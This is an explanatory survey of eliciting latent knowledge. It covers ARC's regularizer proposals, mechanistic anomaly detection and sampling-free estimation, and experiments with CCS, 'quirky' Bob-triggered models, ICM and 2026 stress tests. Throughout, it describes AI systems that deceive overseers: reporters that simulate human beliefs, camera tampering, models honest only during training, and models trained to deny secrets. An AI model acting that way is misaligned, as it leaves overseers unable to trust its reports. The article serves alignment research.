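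Sam Marks's proposal to require the reporter to be continuous won $20,000, the largest award listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Suppose a robber attempts a series of thefts, each time raising a screen that shows a fake picture of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and half as long in each later attempt as in the one before. In the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and, for the first time, goes up entirely between two frames of the video. The theft has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, and the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. The human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine attempts, then abruptly switches to saying the diamond is safe in the tenth.

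Developers could penalize such jumps by comparing the reporter's answers on pairs of scenes that produce similar activations in the predictor. This only works if similar activations represent similar worlds. A predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the list but greatly changes the world it describes. The honest reporter's answers would then jump more than the simulator's. Developers could try to make the predictor use a more continuous representation, but it is unclear whether one always exists. Even in ordinary physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

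A third group of entrants would train a sequence of increasingly capable predictors M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ, each with its own reporter R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ. They would penalize the difference between each reporter and the next, not the complexity of the final reporter. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, so R₁ could well be honest. If each predictor differs only slightly from the last, updating an honest reporter should take a smaller change than turning it into a human simulator. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers similarly expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it that way.

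The breaker's case is a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A predictor can forecast the grid cell by cell, or by tracking "gliders", patterns that travel across it. It could give glider-based forecasts a weight of 1% at first and raise the weight smoothly. But the honest reporter needs a complete new translation for gliders as soon as that weight is above zero. If simulating a person is simpler than the new translation, training will add a simulator for the new part. The result is a hybrid reporter that may be honest or dishonest depending on how the predictor happens to store a fact.

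ARC also awarded prizes to three other kinds of proposal:

- Limiting how many of the predictor's activations a reporter can use fails because it sometimes takes fewer activations to determine what people will believe than what is true.
- Compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it fails because the most compact summary may be a description of what a person would believe, though computing that summary may be infeasible.
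- Using the reporter to make causal interventions on the predictor, then checking whether the consequences are plausible, fails if the reporter treats a small change in one place as an instruction to simulate a person's answers to that "what if".

### Does the diamond look safe for the usual reason?

By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted almost entirely to examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, an idea its original report had ranked as the top candidate. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the predictor. Developers first collect scenes in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, then look for an explanation of why the predictor's computation produces such images. When a new plan leads to a similar image, they check whether the same explanation applies. ARC calls this check *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

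The normal explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, even a perfect copy, the image stays the same but the explanation no longer holds, because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The method's main attraction after the failure of the regularizers is that no one has to translate the predictor's concepts.

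This approach requires a precise notion of explanation. Nobody expects to prove that a complex network will keep predicting a diamond, so ARC wants *heuristic arguments*, which support a best guess and can be revised. A simple one estimates how often two events occur together by multiplying their probabilities, assuming they are independent. If someone later points out a connection between the events, the estimate changes. In 2022, ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on turning such reasoning into mathematics.

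Suppose that the diamond looks safe in each training case for one of three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (70% of cases), a defense stopped the thief (29.9%), or somebody tampered with the camera without the developers noticing (0.1%). The developers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than ε = 1% of cases. In a simplified version of the detector, they call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it covers at least 99% of cases, and they reject a new plan if any plausibly good set fails to explain why the diamond looks safe under that plan. They reject a plan that relies on tampering, because the other two reasons cover 99.9% of cases. They accept a plan that relies on the defense, because every set that covers 99% of cases includes it.

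The same rule would reject an honest defense that accounted for only 0.5% of training cases. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, for example by making ε smaller. It sees a more severe problem when the AI invents a defense that never appeared in training, because the rule may flag it just as it would flag tampering. To address this, ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When any defense works, the two readings agree because the diamond is still there. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings agree because of the robber, so an explanation based on the diamond's safety would no longer account for the agreement. ARC put this idea aside until it had a working account of explanations.

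It also encouraged experiments, because existing models pose hard anomaly detection problems but not hard cases of ELK. For example, detectors worked well on some tasks in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

### Predicting behavior without sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running the network on random inputs. Let M be a model and C a detector that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers want to know the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x so that they can train the model to reduce it. If catastrophes are rare, random testing will probably find none.

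Suppose C outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew the structure could measure each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that an estimator that knows a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the network's parameters and an explanation not much longer than them. It may use about as much computation as running the network 1/ε² times. Its average squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, the error expected from 1/ε² random samples. ARC tests the estimator on randomly chosen questions about the network so that the explanation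 can't just contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, its estimates must never rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives a network's average output as 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would put it at 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because no known structure connects the tested inputs to the rest. This requirement matters for honesty because a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training would pass every sampled test.

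*Competing with sampling* still uses anomaly detection, because a clever model might fool the catastrophe detector, C. It adds a second detector, A, which outputs 1 when an output looks safe for an unusual reason. Training would then reduce the average of the larger of C and A. Only an algorithm has to read the explanations, so they could be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand.

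### Where ARC's program stands

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates the means, variances and higher-order correlations of each layer from those of the layer before. It is guaranteed to beat sampling on average for networks with random weights, as the layers become very wide. According to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve on these methods, the current ones break down as networks get deeper. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

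A random network has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported only partial progress in 2025, on two-layer networks in which training had changed only the second layer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal overview from 2026, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. Scrambling could also make a finished network impossible to analyze, much as it would hide a human simulator in the contest. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each structure as it forms.

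Mechanistic anomaly detection is now optional in the plan and "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The overview's author cannot say how it would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has therefore mostly set aside the part of its research most directly relevant to ELK until it can explain why networks perform well at all.

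David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to doubt the plan was viable. Matolcsi points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An explanation of the network has to include such facts as assumptions. But if it can also include "the model behaves nicely" as an assumption, it won't reveal a model that behaves nicely only until it has a chance to do otherwise.

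An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that ARC now plans to take only facts about the data as given, and to prefer simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. Everything the network computes from those facts needs an explanation. This makes the distinction much clearer, but it commits ARC to explaining far more of the network, which it has not managed to do for trained models.

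Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the program as two bets. He thinks it is very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding such explanations for neural networks is practical. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

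## Can a model's knowledge be recovered without trusting what it says?

While ARC works on a theory of trained networks, other researchers have tried more direct methods on existing language models. Most of these methods examine the model's *activations* rather than its answers. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as whether a statement is true.

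A probe trained on human labels may learn to repeat the labelers' mistakes. *Unsupervised elicitation* is meant to avoid this by recovering a model's knowledge without labels that mark which answers are true.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and searches the activations for something that behaves the same way. It has four steps:

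1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text's activations, and do the same for "No". Without this normalization, the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a probe that converts the normalized activations φ into a probability p = σ(θ·φ + b) that the text is true. Training sets θ and b, and the function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

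Let p⁺ be the probability the probe gives the "Yes" text, and p⁻ the probability it gives the "No" text. The *consistency loss* is [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The *confidence loss* is the square of the smaller probability. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, averaged over all questions.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
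|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence loss stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, and the consistency loss stops it from labeling both answers false. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

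The loss is the same whether the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" or the reverse, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set. They also described a way to settle this, in principle, without labels.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The baseline, *calibrated zero-shot*, took each model's direct answers and adjusted the threshold so that half fell on each side. Excluding one model that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot and 83.7% for a probe trained with true labels. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the model and training a probe with labels.

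Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when a model's answers get worse. They began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions, hoping the model would imitate the mistakes. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This shows that activations can be more reliable than output, but it may not show that the model knew the right answers when it gave wrong ones. The model behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop in accuracy. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie deliberately.

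### Other features are consistent too

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features unrelated to truth can also minimize the CCS loss. Let h(q) be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe on the model's activations could compute every such feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what unsupervised methods find in practice.

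In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a movie review. CCS and two standard unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at judging whether the review was positive. The two standard methods instead sorted the prompts by the added word. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and many of them also sorted by the added word, some with 100% accuracy.

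In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

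A third experiment ruled out that explanation by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer when a new text was about a company, but CCS did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods were mostly accurate in this experiment.

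The consistency loss may not be responsible for much of CCS's success. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as with CCS, by finding the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. This technique, principal component analysis (PCA), doesn't use the rule that the two probabilities should add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues also found that PCA and CCS agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

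For ELK, the most worrying alternative feature is what a human would believe, which the human simulator tracks. A person fooled by the vault's camera still has consistent beliefs about the diamond, so a probe for those beliefs could also have zero loss. Adding more rules of logic might not help.

Burns considered this problem when introducing the method, and expected future models to represent only a few truth-like features, such as "what a human would say" and "what the model believes". Researchers could search for all of them and then work out which was the model's own belief. Even with 1,024 candidates, identifying the right one would take only 10 bits of information. Questions too hard for any human could help, because the feature for human belief should give a probability near 50% while the feature for the model's belief should give one near 0% or 100%.

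Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few candidates. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Burns's clue could separate the model's beliefs from those of a person who admits not knowing, but an overconfident character's beliefs would pass the same test. Burns also guessed that the language models of the time represented only roughly what a human would say is true. If so, CCS could have scored well on these datasets without finding any belief of the model's own.

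### Models that answer wrongly when they see "Bob"

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give false answers despite knowing better, so that they could test probes on them. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for example, a model with "Bob" in its prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

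The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. In Bob's prompts they differ, so the test shows which one the probe learned.

Mallen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the same ranking score as in the tampering experiments. Here it is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts each probe recovered:

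(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

The best probe, which was trained with labels, recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. It still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes trained on the network's middle layers generalized best, while those trained on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

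CCS recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test, and only 15% after training on all the prompts, including Bob's. This weakens a main argument for unsupervised methods, that they can learn directly from questions nobody can label. CCS was also sensitive to wording. With one model, it recovered 67% of the gap when every prompt used the same template, but essentially none when the templates varied. The best probe trained on labels fell only from 87% to 83%. In CCS's favor, its probes rarely switched to tracking the model's false output.

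Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple version of ARC's anomaly detection. For each of Alice's easy questions, they collected the outputs of probes at every layer into a list of numbers. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to these lists and measured how far new examples fell from its center. The best detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, which means a randomly chosen hard question from Bob scored as more unusual than one from Alice about 95% of the time. The detectors' training data included none of Bob's prompts. They were less accurate on datasets where the models behaved similarly for Alice and Bob, which suggests they were not just detecting Bob's name.

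These experiments are good evidence that a model's activations can reveal the truth even when its output is false. They do not show that the probes would work on facts that no human knows, because the researchers knew the right answer to every question.

A well-chosen prompt may work better than a probe on models that hide what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Examining the models' internals helped another AI guess the secret, but starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" worked better, with success rates above 90% in two of the three settings.

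### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it to find a set of labels that make sense together, according to a model that has only been trained to predict text. They score a labeled dataset D as

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

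P(D) measures *mutual predictability*. For each label, the researchers show the model all the other labels and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the missing one. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. It is high when the labels follow a concept the model recognizes, such as whether a math solution is correct. Labeling everything "true" would also be very predictable, so I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

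Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It typically starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor initial labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

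On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models trained this way reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on true labels. On GSM8K, where the task was to check solutions to school math problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. CCS reached 63.0% and 67.0% on the two tasks.

Wen and colleagues also tested a task at which models are much better than people. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to choose which was more likely to be the man's. ICM reached 80% accuracy, about the same as training on true labels, while human annotators reached 60%. This result bears most directly on ELK because the method recovered an ability that the model's human supervisors lacked.

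ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun and asking the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, as they expected, since the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Similarly, a developer who wants the truth may instead get another concept, such as what most people believe, if that concept is more prominent.

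Later work also weakened the main results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that giving the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labeled examples. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the task clear to the model. A simple method closed 83–100% of the gap by feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples and removing contradictions.

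Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information about the true labels. Its consistency rule required answers to the same question to share a label whenever their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule forces the model to label them all true or all false. A model that recognizes one obvious error then gets the others right without having to judge them separately. The GSM8K rule compares only the numerical answers, so it doesn't leak the true labels.

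They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On one dataset, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Without true labels, a developer would not have known when to stop. Their simpler methods did worse than training on true labels on larger datasets. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points when the labels were true, but mostly did not help the unsupervised methods.

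### The 2026 stress tests

All these datasets were unusually favorable to unsupervised methods. They contained roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every question had an objective answer, and usually no other feature was more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that each lacked one of these advantages. They tested unsupervised methods alongside probes trained only on easy labeled questions (easy-to-hard generalization).

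The first challenge was a distracting feature. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen math solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent to the model. The problem also occurred without added text. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

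The second challenge was unbalanced training data. A developer looking for malicious code, for example, will mostly have examples of safe code. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at separating safe commands from malicious ones. The imbalance did not affect an easy-to-hard probe, which trained on a separate set of easy questions. That probe reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the math problems, CCS did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but worse when every solution was right.

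The third challenge mixed math solutions with political claims that have no objective answer. A good method would score the political claims near the middle of the scale, but all the methods scored them about as confidently as the math, or more so. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes two reasons. Some methods distinguished math from politics instead of true from false. Others treated political opinions as facts, and one labeled every liberal answer correct.

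No method was reliable on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. They also tried training a probe on both the CCS loss and easy labeled questions. Both approaches helped only partly. For example, one combination of PCA probes was not distracted by political leaning but failed on a similar test with offensive comments.

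The tests did not include models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, or methods such as full ICM that train the model itself. But they show a practical problem with any method meant for questions nobody can answer. If a developer used one to check whether an AI was breaking the law in ways people would not notice, the developer would have no true labels to show that the method had found the wrong feature.
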